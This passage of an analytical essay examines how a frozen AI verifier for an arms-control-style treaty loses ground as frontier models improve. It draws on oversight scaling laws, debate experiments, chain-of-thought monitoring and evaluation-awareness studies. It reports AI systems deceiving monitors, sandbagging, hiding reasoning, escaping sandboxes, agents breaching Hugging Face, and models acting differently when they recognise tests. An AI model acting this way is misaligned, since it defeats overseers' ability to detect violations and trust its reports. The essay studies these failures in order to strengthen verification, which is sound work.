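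The rule assumes that the verifier starts level with the frontier, which is optimistic. Both states would have to inspect the weights, and the owner of a leading commercial model may not want to hand them over. The parties might then choose a model whose weights are already public. Kimi K3, one of the strongest of these, scored 157.3 when the Chinese company Moonshot released it in July 2026, 5.2 points below the best score at the time. If *g₀* is this initial shortfall, the gap becomes

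g₀ + r(D + t)

With six months of certification, Kimi K3 would enter service almost 13 points behind.

Unreleased models add to the shortfall, because a verifier installed at a developer would have to monitor them too, and the public index leaves them out. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that Anthropic had three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. At 15 points a year, the shortfall grows by another 1.25 points for each month such a model is ahead of the public frontier.

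### More work to check

A verifier that monitors an AI developer has to check a growing amount of increasingly difficult material, because AI systems now write much of the developer's code and do part of its research. The available figures come from the companies themselves. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February, but its own models made the ratings.

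These are shares, so they don't show how much the total has grown. Spending on AI agents gives some indication. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October, at list prices, 62% more than in September. At the 90th percentile the figure was $23,000, about twice the previous month's. One month's growth doesn't establish a trend, and spending doesn't directly measure how much code was written. But prices are also falling. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says that GPT-6.2 Astra beats GPT-6 Astra on a test of multistep professional work at less than a third of the cost. A developer could therefore produce much more work for the verifier to check without spending more.

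Random sampling does not solve this if the violation stays the same size while the amount of honest work grows. Suppose a developer merges 10,000 code changes a month and ten of them, or 0.1%, serve a forbidden purpose. By the earlier rule of 3/*f*, the verifier needs to read about 3,000 changes to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the ten. If the total triples and the developer still needs only ten illicit changes, the verifier has to read about 9,000 for the same chance.

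A frozen verifier can handle some of this growth without an update, because the parties can run more copies of it. The hashes stay the same, although the agreement has to allow for more chips. Adding inspectors is harder, and inspectors from both sides have to resolve every false alarm. If the verifier wrongly flags 1% of honest changes, it produces about 30 false alarms when it reads 3,000 honest changes a month and about 90 when it reads 9,000.

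Honest mistakes make the verifier's job harder, because it has to distinguish them from sabotage made to look like a mistake. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* notes that work AI agents appear to have finished can contain errors that need substantial human correction.

AI-run research also changes the evidence available to inspectors. OpenAI estimates that its agents succeed without help in 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs and 35% of tasks that involve launching them. As agents take over this work, fewer engineers know what a training run was for, so inspectors have fewer people to interview. AI systems also write more of the messages and logs that make up the record.

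### Will the pace hold?

Most of the dispute over future progress is about whether AI has begun to speed up its own development. InfoCity reports that OpenAI now rates GPT-6.2 Astra as "high" for AI self-improvement, the first of its public models to reach that level. The rating concerns the model's ability to accelerate AI development, so it is a warning that progress may speed up, but it doesn't measure how fast progress is.

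METR came closer to a measurement when it spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's research from the inside. Its report of 5 November 2026 used Anthropic's own version of the ECI. According to The Indian Express, METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster scaling of training compute had not caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty.

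Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Infobae also lists METR's own reservations. The true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more exceptional than it is. But automating more of the research could accelerate progress further, and METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months, although it had little confidence in that conclusion.

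Some commentators expect the acceleration to continue. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that Anthropic's estimates had risen within weeks from at least 1.5 times the earlier pace to 1.7 times. "RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. Mowshowitz thinks there is a substantial chance, though below 50%, that an AI able to fully automate AI research will exist in 2027. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considers it more likely, according to his *Quickly, There's No Time*. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon and has called for a pause. If they are right, the gap will grow faster every month rather than at a fixed rate.

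The public record shows no sustained doubling of the pace. Epoch AI describes the best scores since September 2024 as a straight line, and GPT-6 Astra scored only slightly above it. METR's finding can also be true, because it covers one company and includes unreleased models. Anthropic was also catching up for part of the period. In September 2025, its best released model was 3 points behind GPT-5, and in June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had the highest score of any model. About 3 of the 15.5 points that Anthropic gained in between therefore came from catching up. That is too little to explain a 1.9-fold acceleration, but it shows that one company can speed up more than the frontier does.

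Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks benchmarks overstate how much AI can do at work and how fast that is growing. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that tasks with automatic scoring are tidier than real ones. He points to internal data from OpenAI and Google that show much shorter time horizons than METR's. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

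OpenAI's figures support him on the length of the time horizon but are less clear on how fast it grows. From March to October, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A rough curve through these numbers puts the 50% horizon at a little under an hour in March and a little over two hours in October. The October figure is far below METR's 16 hours, but the horizon doubles about every five months, not much slower than METR's measure.

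How fast the gap opens depends partly on the chosen success rate. A system that can try many times may need to deceive the verifier only once, so the relevant measure is its horizon at a success rate of 50% or less. The verifier needs to be right nearly every time, and Naam's evidence suggests that such reliability improves more slowly.

Others expect progress to slow. The philosopher Toby Ord predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+" in a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his work on AI and compute. One argument is that developers have recently gained a lot by moving computing power into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. They cannot keep increasing reinforcement learning's share of computing power, so further gains will eventually require more computing power overall. An agreement between companies or states to slow development would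 also reduce *r*.

The time a frozen verifier takes to fall 10 points behind varies across these forecasts. If progress returned to its pace before April 2024, 8 points a year, it would take 15 months. At 15 points a year, it takes 8 months. If the whole frontier sped up by METR's factor of 1.9, to about 28 points a year, it would take a little over 4 months. At that rate, a verifier that needed six months of certification would already be about 14 points behind on its first day of use.

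## How does oversight weaken as the gap widens?

The parties cannot work out how many more violations a verifier will miss just from knowing that it is 15 ECI points behind. On some tasks the loss may be close to zero, while on others a year's progress may leave a once-reliable check no better than chance. Researchers measure the loss by having weaker models oversee stronger ones and counting how often the weaker model succeeds.

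### Four games between an overseer and its opponent

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had 14 language models play such games against each other. Each model played both roles: the *Guard*, which tries to catch its opponent, and the *Houdini*, which tries to avoid being caught. From the win rates of all the pairings, the team calculated two Elo ratings for each model, one for each role. If the Guard's rating is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard wins with probability

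p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

With equal ratings, the Guard wins half the games. If it leads by 400 points, its odds of winning are ten to one, a 91% chance. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) explains that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, and that the odds of winning are one player's strength divided by the other's. Adding points to a rating therefore multiplies the odds.

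For general ability, the team used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The models ranged from Llama 3.2 3B, at 1103 points, to a version of GPT-4o, at 1377. The team then asked how a model's rating in a game depends on its general rating *g*, and proposed a line with two flat ends:

- below some level g₁, the model cannot really play, and extra ability makes no difference
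- between g₁ and g₂, each extra point of general ability adds a fixed number of points in the game
- above g₂, the model already plays as well as the game allows, and extra ability again makes no difference

All three parts appeared in a counting game where two players take turns raising a count by one to four, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The weakest models played badly. Play improved steadily with general ability among those in the middle, and improved no further among the strongest, which had found the winning strategy.

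The four oversight games are less tidy, and the slopes of the fitted lines differ from one to the next.

| Game | The Guard's task | Guard's rating as general ability rises | Houdini's rating as general ability rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify the secret killer among them | Rises | Rises less steeply |
| Debate | A judge picks the right answer after two debaters argue opposite sides | Rises | Flat |
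| Code audit | An auditor looks for a hidden flaw in a short program | Almost flat | Rises steeply |
| Wargame | A monitor tries to stop a fictional company's AI from escaping | Rises | Roughly flat |

The code audit is the closest to a verifier's work, and its result looks the worst. Auditors hardly improved as their general ability rose, while the models hiding the flaws improved a lot. The auditors started with a large advantage, so even the strongest flaw-hiding models won only about half their games against the weakest auditors. But the team's summary post, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, warns that a future model could be better at hiding flaws than at finding them.

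Reassuringly, though, the steep slope mostly reflects the ability to write working code. A Houdini also lost if its altered program did not work as intended, and weaker models often failed at that before an auditor saw anything. Among the flaws that did work, those written by stronger models were no harder to detect. Once nearly every attempt works, models can't gain much more by writing more reliable code, and the auditor's success depends only on how well the flaws are hidden. The models in the experiment date from 2023 to early 2025, so their results cannot show whether today's models, which are much better at programming, also hide flaws better.

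The audit was also easier than a real one. The programs were short solutions to competition problems, whereas real attacks can extend over many files, and Engels and colleagues note that the flaws were often obvious to humans. The scoring did not penalise false alarms, although a treaty verifier that flagged everything would be useless. An auditor won whenever it flagged a flawed program, so it could have had a perfect record by flagging every program it saw.

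The wargame's flat line is weaker evidence than it appears. A third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrated each game and decided at the end whether the AI had escaped. The researchers found that strong and weak models used similar strategies, which may explain why the strong ones did not escape more often. The narrator, a model of modest ability, may also have failed to recognise a better plan. The summary post describes the escaping AI as improving slowly rather than staying level. Either way, describing an escape to a narrator is much easier than carrying one out.

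In all four games, the researchers told the models to deceive instead of training them to, because they could not retrain the commercial ones. A model trained over a long period to get past a particular verifier might do much better.

### When only one side improves

Engels and colleagues recommend oversight tasks in which the Guard improves quickly with general ability and the Houdini slowly. For a frozen verifier, only the second half of this advice matters at first, because its own rating stays where it was on the day of the freeze. Let *m* be the number of points that a system gains as Houdini for each point of general ability. If the frontier's general rating rises by *x* points, then

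new odds = old odds × 10^(−mx/400)

The odds of catching the system fall tenfold for every 400/*m* points of frontier progress and halve for every 120/*m* points. Suppose the verifier wins 90% of the time when the parties freeze it, which is odds of nine to one. After 400/*m* points of progress, the odds are 0.9 to one, and the verifier wins 47% of the time. The table shows the same calculation for several illustrative slopes.

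| Slope *m* | After 100 points | After 200 points | After 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 84% | 74% |
| 1 | 84% | 74% | 47% |
| 2 | 74% | 47% | 8% |

A verifier with a large initial margin takes longer to become unreliable. If its detection rate starts at 99%, it is still 91% after a tenfold fall in its odds, and it reaches 50% only after a second tenfold fall. But its miss rate rises ninefold during the first fall, from 1% to 9%. The parties would notice this only if they kept testing the verifier against current systems, since its results on the original test cases would not change.

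In the model, replacing the verifier with one that is *x* points stronger multiplies its odds of success by 10^(m_G·x/400), where m_G is the Guard's slope. In the code audit, this slope was almost zero, so a newer auditor would have recovered little of what the old one lost. The parties would have gained more by making the task easier, for example by requiring simpler code. In debate, the judge's slope was positive and the debaters' was flat, so updating the judge would have improved its performance, even though an old judge would not have got worse as the debaters grew stronger.

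The line is flat at both ends. Further progress does not hurt the verifier if the overseen system can already do the task as well as anyone could. If the system cannot yet do the task at all, progress does not hurt the verifier at first, but then suddenly does. To distinguish these two cases, tests at the time of the freeze would have to show why the system fails, because the line is flat in both.

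### From points to months

To turn this into a schedule, the parties need to know how fast Arena ratings rise. The ratings that Engels and colleagues used give a rough range. Meta's rating rose from 1207 points for Llama 3 70B (April 2024) to 1255 for Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024), or about 75 points a year for a model of constant size. Google's rose from 1131 for Gemini Pro (December 2023) to 1356 for Gemini 2.0 Flash (February 2025), or about 190 points a year. Neither pair tracks the top of the ranking, and Google was catching up with OpenAI during this period.

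At these rates, a gain of 400 points takes between two and a little over five years. A year after the freeze, a verifier that started at 90% would be at 75 to 85% if *m* is 1, or 50 to 79% if *m* is 2. That year could be six months of certification followed by six months of service.

These figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates. Arena voters reward pleasant style as well as ability, and Engels and colleagues suspect that this distorted the results of some weaker models. Many of the voters' questions are also easy for current models. When both answers are good, the vote is close to a toss-up, so a big improvement on very hard tasks may add only a few points. The experiment covers a range of 274 points, which the frontier crosses in about 17 months at 190 points a year. Estimates for larger gaps assume that the straight line continues beyond that range.

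### Weak judges of strong debaters

Debate is the most studied way to let a weak judge benefit from a strong system's ability. Two copies of the system argue for opposite answers, and the judge decides between them. If one debater gives a false argument, the other has the skill and the incentive to expose it.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., Google DeepMind, 2024) reports an early large test comparing debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge hears a single adviser who argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half. Debate gave better results than consultancy on every type of task, but did not always beat letting the judge answer alone. Its advantage was clearest when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see.

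In consultancy, by contrast, stronger advisers made judges less accurate because the judges agreed with them more often, according to an experiment by Khan and colleagues summarised in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025). A stronger overseen system can therefore help or hurt the judge, depending on whether an equally strong opponent argues against it.

The line for debaters in the table of games is flat because two debaters of equal ability cancel out each other's gains. But a developer that explains its own logs to a verifier has no opponent, like the lone adviser. For a real debate, the other state would need to run a comparable system next to the evidence, and that system could send data home only through the verifier. Its builders would have to keep it current, although the judge could stay frozen.

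The evidence on debate is also limited. Engels and colleagues used only 20 questions from each of four datasets, and on one, BoolQ, neither judges nor debaters improved much with general ability. Their debaters always argued in earnest, but advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge. A judge who guesses is right half the time in a two-sided debate, so the Elo formula exaggerates the decline once a judge's accuracy nears 50%.

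Experiments also show that extra information does not always help human judges evaluate a model's answers. Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people difficult questions and let them talk to a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which made them more accurate when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, participants looked up the model's claims online and became more confident in its answers, even the wrong ones.

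The team also revisited a more optimistic experiment from 2022, in which people working with a model outperformed both unaided people and the model alone. On factual questions, participants may have done well by answering when they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the model. That works only while the judge has knowledge the model lacks, and this advantage shrinks as models improve. A frozen verifier's general knowledge is older than that of the systems it monitors, but it may have access to evidence from elsewhere in the data centre that need not be visible to a monitored system.

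Deference is especially hard to notice in treaty verification, where most declarations are true. If 99% are true, a verifier that accepts every declaration is 99% accurate but catches no violations. The parties therefore need to test it on planted violations and record those results separately.

A stronger judge also seems to help when its scores are used for training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) varied the size of a judge model and of the model trained on its scores. Doubling the size of either was associated with a fitted gain of 113 to 186 Elo points in the trained model's quality. These numbers are provisional because the experiment had only 16 configurations and no repeated runs to measure chance variation.

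### Grading a system that is more accurate than the grader

Sometimes the parties want to know how often a system follows a rule or answers correctly, rather than whether it did so in one case. Human inspectors could check a random sample, but their time is expensive. An appealing alternative is to have the verifier grade thousands of cases and use a few human checks to correct its bias.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024) that if a judge is no more accurate than the system it grades, its verdicts can reduce the number of cases humans must check by at most half, no matter how many verdicts it gives.

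The reason is easiest to see with yes-or-no questions, where exactly one of the judge and the system is right whenever they disagree. If the system is at least as accurate as the judge overall, it is right in at least half of these disagreements. So when the judge marks an answer as wrong, the answer is at least as likely to be right as wrong.

Suppose the system and the judge are each right 90% of the time. In the best case, they agree on 80 of 100 answers, all of them correct, and disagree on 20, of which the system gets ten right. The only remaining uncertainty is in those 20, where the system is equally likely to be right or wrong. The number of human checks needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance, which is p(1 − p) for a yes-or-no outcome with probability *p*. Without the judge, the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 per answer. With the judge, it averages 0.2 × 0.5 ×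 0.5 = 0.05, so the inspectors still need 0.05/0.09, or 56%, of the original sample. This share approaches one half as the accuracy of both approaches 100%, but never falls below it.

Estimating a 90% success rate to within three percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 384 human checks. Using the weaker judge in the example would reduce that number to about 213. Running more copies of the judge would not reduce the number further.

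The theorem assumes the humans check a random sample. They could reduce their work further by checking only cases where the verifier and the system disagree, but they would then have to assume the system is honest whenever the two agree. That assumption would be false if the system had learned to deceive this verifier.

The limit applies to a frozen verifier once the monitored system becomes more accurate than the verifier at the task. From then on, some minimum number of human inspectors is needed, however cheap computing becomes. But the theorem concerns average rates, so a weaker verifier can still find individual violations, as long as someone checks its alarms.

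### Reading a stronger system's reasoning

A monitor that sees only finished code has to infer the intent behind it. If the monitor can also read the chain of thought, and finds a line like "this makes the test pass without solving the problem", it needs much less skill to catch the problem. A monitor that reads the chain of thought may therefore remain effective across a larger capability gap.

In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4o read the chain of thought of a stronger reasoning model, from the o3-mini generation, that was learning to solve programming tasks. GPT-4o was effective at detecting when the stronger model cheated on the tests, and it did much better with the chain of thought than with the actions alone.

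The more recent *Thinking Out Loud* (Coffey, Odoi and colleagues, 2026) used a far smaller monitor, a version of Qwen with 2 billion parameters, in staged negotiations over a used car. The seller knew that the transmission was failing and would cost about $6,000 to replace, but had instructions to hide this. The monitor compared the seller's reasoning with what the seller told the buyer and warned the buyer when the two conflicted. Like a frozen verifier, it retained nothing from one message to the next.

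The monitor was the same in every trial, while the sellers ranged from a model of its own size to one more than a hundred times larger. The researchers read 20 of the alerts for each seller to see how many were justified. Multiplying the number of alerts by the justified share gives a rough count of the real deceptions the monitor found.

| Seller | Alerts per 100 negotiations | Justified alerts in the sample | Estimated real deceptions found |
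|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 2 billion parameters | 179 | 13 of 20 | 116 |
| Qwen, 235 billion parameters | 83 to 108, depending on the buyer | 18 of 20 | 75 to 97 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96 | 19 of 20 | 91 |

The monitor's alerts were more reliable with the stronger sellers, the opposite of what one would expect from the capability gap. The smallest seller often got confused about its role, and the monitor wrongly flagged this confusion as deceit. Samples of 20 are small, though, so a result of 18 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 70 to 97%.

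Coffey and colleagues suspect that the larger models set off fewer alerts because their long, complicated reasoning overwhelmed the monitor or hid more from it, not because they were more honest. After correction for false alarms, the difference between small and large sellers is much smaller than in the raw counts, but some of it remains. The experiment shows that a tiny monitor can give useful warnings about a much larger model. Because nobody counted the deceptions that the monitor missed, it does not show what share of them such a monitor catches, and a treaty would depend on that number.

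A mid-sized buyer facing the 235-billion-parameter seller walked away from 8% of negotiations without the monitor and 41% with its warnings. Telling the seller about the monitor raised this to 56%, though the number of alerts stayed about the same (109, compared with 103 when the seller wasn't told). The smallest buyer still accepted most of the large seller's deals despite the warnings. Alerts are of limited use if the recipient can be persuaded to ignore them, so the agreement should specify in advance what happens after an alert.

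Both experiments used models that wrote out their intentions in readable language. Some newer systems' reasoning is harder to read, which would take away much of the weak monitor's advantage.

### What more computing time can buy

The parties can give a frozen verifier more time to think about each case without changing its weights. OpenAI's December 2025 evaluations of chain-of-thought monitoring suggest that this works. A weak monitor got better at judging a stronger system when it had more computing time, and it improved faster if it could also read the system's chain of thought.

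Each further gain from extra thinking time takes more computing power, however. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* describes the benefit as linear in the logarithm of computing power, so each improvement of the same size requires multiplying the computing power again. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) offers a reference point: a model that makes independent attempts at a task and keeps the best one gains exactly 400 Elo points for each tenfold increase in computing power. If ten attempts compete with one other attempt by the same model, each of the eleven is equally likely to be the best, so the ten win with odds of ten to one, which corresponds to a 400-point Elo difference.

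If a verifier gains *s* points per tenfold increase, keeping its odds constant while the frontier advances by *x* points requires

10^(mx/s) times the computing power

With *m* at 1, *s* at 400 and the frontier advancing by 190 points a year, the verifier needs three times as much computing power after one year and nine times as much after two. If it gains only 200 points per tenfold increase, it needs nine times as much after one year and about eighty times as much after two. A few doublings are affordable for a verifier that handles a limited number of cases, and they might extend its useful life by a year or so, but not indefinitely.

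Even the 400-point rate is probably optimistic for a verifier, because it requires some way to recognise the best attempt, and a verdict on whether someone is lying usually cannot be tested the way a program can. The verifier can instead judge the same case several times and take a majority vote, as the auditors did in the code game, with five votes each. If each vote is independently right 70% of the time, a majority of five is right 84% of the time. If each is right only 45% of the time, the majority does worse, at 41%. More votes therefore help only on cases the verifier would usually get right anyway. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain is smaller than it would be with independent votes.

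The parties freeze the computing time per case along with other settings. If they want to increase it as the frontier advances, they can write a schedule of increases into the agreement at the start, so that the increases do not require a new inspection.

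## What does a frozen verifier miss for reasons other than lack of capability?

More computing time or a newer model can help a verifier that has the right evidence but draws the wrong conclusion, but neither helps if the evidence doesn't contain the answer. For example, when a model scores low on a test of dangerous capabilities, the record can look the same whether the model tried and failed or deliberately held back. To tell the two apart, the verifier needs a second run of the test under different conditions.

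### What a single record can show

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, measured how much this limits AI monitors. The limit depends on how different the records of compliant and violating systems are. If P₀(x) is the probability that a compliant system produces record *x*, and P₁(x) is the same for a violating system, the *total variation distance* is

TV = ½ Σ |P₀(x) − P₁(x)|

It is 0 if both kinds of system produce the same records equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same record. A monitor's *balanced accuracy* is the average of two shares, the violations it flags and the compliant cases it passes, so guessing gives 50%. For any monitor that sees one record,

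balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + TV/2

The numbers below are invented to show how this works for the capability test.

| Score on the test | Model that tries its best | Model that holds back | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| Medium | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| High | 10% | 0% | 10 points |

The differences add up to 40 points, so TV is 0.2 and no monitor can exceed 60% accuracy. The best strategy is to flag every low score, which catches 80% of the models that hold back and passes 40% of the honest ones, for an average of 60%. A more intelligent monitor could not do better, because it would still have only the score to use.

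The inequality is a classical result. Xu used it to measure how much of the available evidence language models use. In the experiment, an assistant serves several customers, and a monitor must decide whether a reply gave one customer's data to another. There are 40 kinds of personal data, each with four equally plausible values. If the assistant tells a customer an address, the monitor cannot know whether it is the right customer's address, so TV is 0. Xu then replaced a growing share of the leaked values with data of the wrong kind, such as a blood group where the address should be, until TV reached 1.

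At that point, a 20-line program that checked whether the value fitted the field was right every time. Nine language models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 60.9%, and the best reached 70%. Xu detected no link between a model's capability and its shortfall, but points out that an experiment with nine models could have revealed only a large effect. All nine are also much less capable than current frontier models, and a newer model might detect the blood group without help.

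Adding an instruction to check whether the value was of the right kind raised the average of seven models from 58.9% to 83.8%. When TV was 0, the models stayed at chance even with this instruction, as the inequality requires. Xu could not explain the remaining 16 points, and lack of capability may account for some of them.

### Evidence, and a rule for using it

Xu also tested giving the monitor more evidence. One way to get it is to repeat the customer's request after changing the other customer's data. If the reply changes, the assistant has leaked information. The table shows average balanced accuracy for cases that no monitor could decide from one record.

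| Evidence | No comparison rule | With a comparison rule |
|---|---|---|
| One record | 50.5% | 50.4% (the monitor had to imagine the second run) |
| Records of two actual runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The customer's true data | 68.2% | 100% |

When the models imagined the second run, the value they gave matched the real one 1.2% of the time, worse than a random choice among four options, because they mostly repeated the value they had just seen.

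A stronger verifier may therefore be no better than the old one if the treaty doesn't provide for the second run and the rule. The parties can provide for both and still keep the verifier frozen, by negotiating a right to re-run monitored systems under changed conditions and writing the comparison rule into the verifier's instructions. They have to plan for this before the freeze, because the instructions are frozen too.

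The rule also has to specify what to compare. AI systems word their answers differently each time, so Xu had the monitors compare only the requested value. With four runs, the monitors were right 99.3% of the time, but they caught only 1.4% of the leaks that appeared elsewhere in the reply. Monitors that looked for any difference caught 90.4% of those leaks but also wrongly flagged 75.7% of the clean replies. Small changes in how often a system does something are also hard to detect, since a difference one-tenth the size takes about a hundred times as many runs.

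A verifier that passes one test of this kind may fail another. Xu repeated the experiment with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. With two runs and a rule, the models averaged 83.9%, but individual scores ranged from 50 to 100%. GPT-4o mini, which had been nearly perfect at detecting leaks, was at chance on sycophancy.

When Xu also let the models answer "cannot verify" in undecidable cases, they did so only 12.6% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B approved 98% of the leaks, while Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of the clean replies. A treaty verifier should have this third answer available and, judging by these results, clear instructions on when to give it. Adding the answer sacrifices little secrecy, since each verdict can then reveal at most 1.6 bits instead of one.

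Xu's first version of the experiment contained a mistake that inspectors could easily repeat. Two frontier models had approved all 40 sets of values as undecidable. A simple statistical test then showed that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, so a monitor could beat chance just by picking the larger or later value. Correcting the mistake overturned three of Xu's findings. States that ask AI models to approve the verifier's test cases should also check those cases mechanically.

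### Groups of agents

Some violations are visible only across hundreds of records. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A verifier built to read one agent's log at a time would have found only a small part of the evidence in each log. Checking every pair of logs would have required about 720,000 comparisons.

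Giving a monitor more history does not solve this by itself. Xu cites an experiment by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland in which an attacker spread sabotage over several code changes. Monitors that only saw more of the earlier changes remained easy to evade. Adding a monitor that kept a list of suspicious connections between changes cut the evasion rate from 93% to 47%. The agreement would have to include such a list among a frozen verifier's inputs.

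OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring and replayed the July incident through it. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their isolated environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI already knew about this attack when it ran the test. A September incident is better evidence because the monitoring took less than 15 minutes to flag a model that had reached the live internet, but that incident did not involve a large group of agents. OpenAI could also improve its monitoring between July and September, which the owners of a frozen verifier could not do.

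### Reasoning that is harder to read

Reading the chain of thought gives a weak monitor an advantage, but *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) warned that this advantage might be fragile. The evidence still looked good in March 2026, when OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found that models had little control over what they wrote while reasoning.

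Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that Astra controlled its reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to write down anything incriminating. According to Forkast, the score on OpenAI's measure of control rose from 16.1% to 60.9%. When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected and could sometimes hide sabotage. These results show what Astra can do when instructed. OpenAI found no hidden messages in Astra's reasoning, and Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol.

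*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports similar changes from AISI's tests of several developers' models, some of them faster than AISI had expected. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, gives some of the figures. Without writing down any working, earlier models could solve mathematics problems that take a strong competition student about 6 minutes, while Astra solved problems that take about 40 minutes. A system that can do more reasoning without writing it down has less need to write down a plan that a monitor could read.

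AISI also had models try to escape a simulated isolated environment while a monitor watched only their actions. In the least protected version, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so unnoticed escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that required the most complicated actions.

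Part of the change comes from design decisions. Astra uses a *looped Transformer*, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly and can therefore compute more before it writes anything. Experts interviewed by Fortune (2026) were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces better unwritten reasoning to stronger initial training and some architectural changes, and better control of written reasoning to reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data. The paper treats both measures as imperfect proxies, but expects more capable models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

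Training can also make a model easier to monitor. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) kept the monitor fixed and varied how they trained two small reasoning models. They scored monitorability by multiplying the share of relevant cases that the monitor flagged by the share of other cases that it correctly passed. A final stage of instruction-following training raised the best score from 0.54 to 0.64 for one model and from 0.42 to 0.57 for the other. Greater capability did not reliably make reasoning more readable, and training on science problems alone made one model less monitorable on several tasks.

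*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. It improved monitorability in all three test models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. Whether either method works on a frontier system is unknown, but the results suggest that a treaty could usefully require developers to keep their systems' reasoning readable enough for the frozen verifier to pass an agreed test. The treaty would also have to forbid developers from using the verifier's verdicts as a training reward, because earlier work cited by Xiong and colleagues found that such rewards made reasoning less monitorable.

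A newer verifier may not make better use of the monitored model's reasoning. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra monitored GPT-6 Astra. The newer model missed 19% of the violations when it was given only the actions and 51% when it was also given the full reasoning. OpenAI has not published the number of cases or explained the result, so generalising from it would be unwise. AISI is concerned that models from the same family may share blind spots. The parties should at least test a verifier with and without the reasoning before deciding what to show it.

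### Tests that models recognise

If the parties freeze a set of test scenarios along with the verifier, so that every new system faces the same test, scenarios that seemed real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI has found each generation of its models to be better at recognising tests. Newer models notice made-up data and inconsistent replies from simulated tools.

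A system that recognises a test can behave worse in it than in real use. OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings, and compared the results with the models' behaviour in similar real situations. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7% of the test runs, compared with 4.6 to 23.5% of the real cases. Yet all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their behaviour depended heavily on what they thought the test was for. They respected the warnings in 61.3% of the runs where they guessed the purpose correctly, but in only 22.8% of those where they thought they had to resist malicious instructions. A verifier relying on such a test could wrongly accuse an honest developer. The researchers caution that the test cases only approximately matched the real ones.

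These percentages count only suspicions that the models wrote down. As reasoning becomes less readable, more of these suspicions may go unrecorded. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra.

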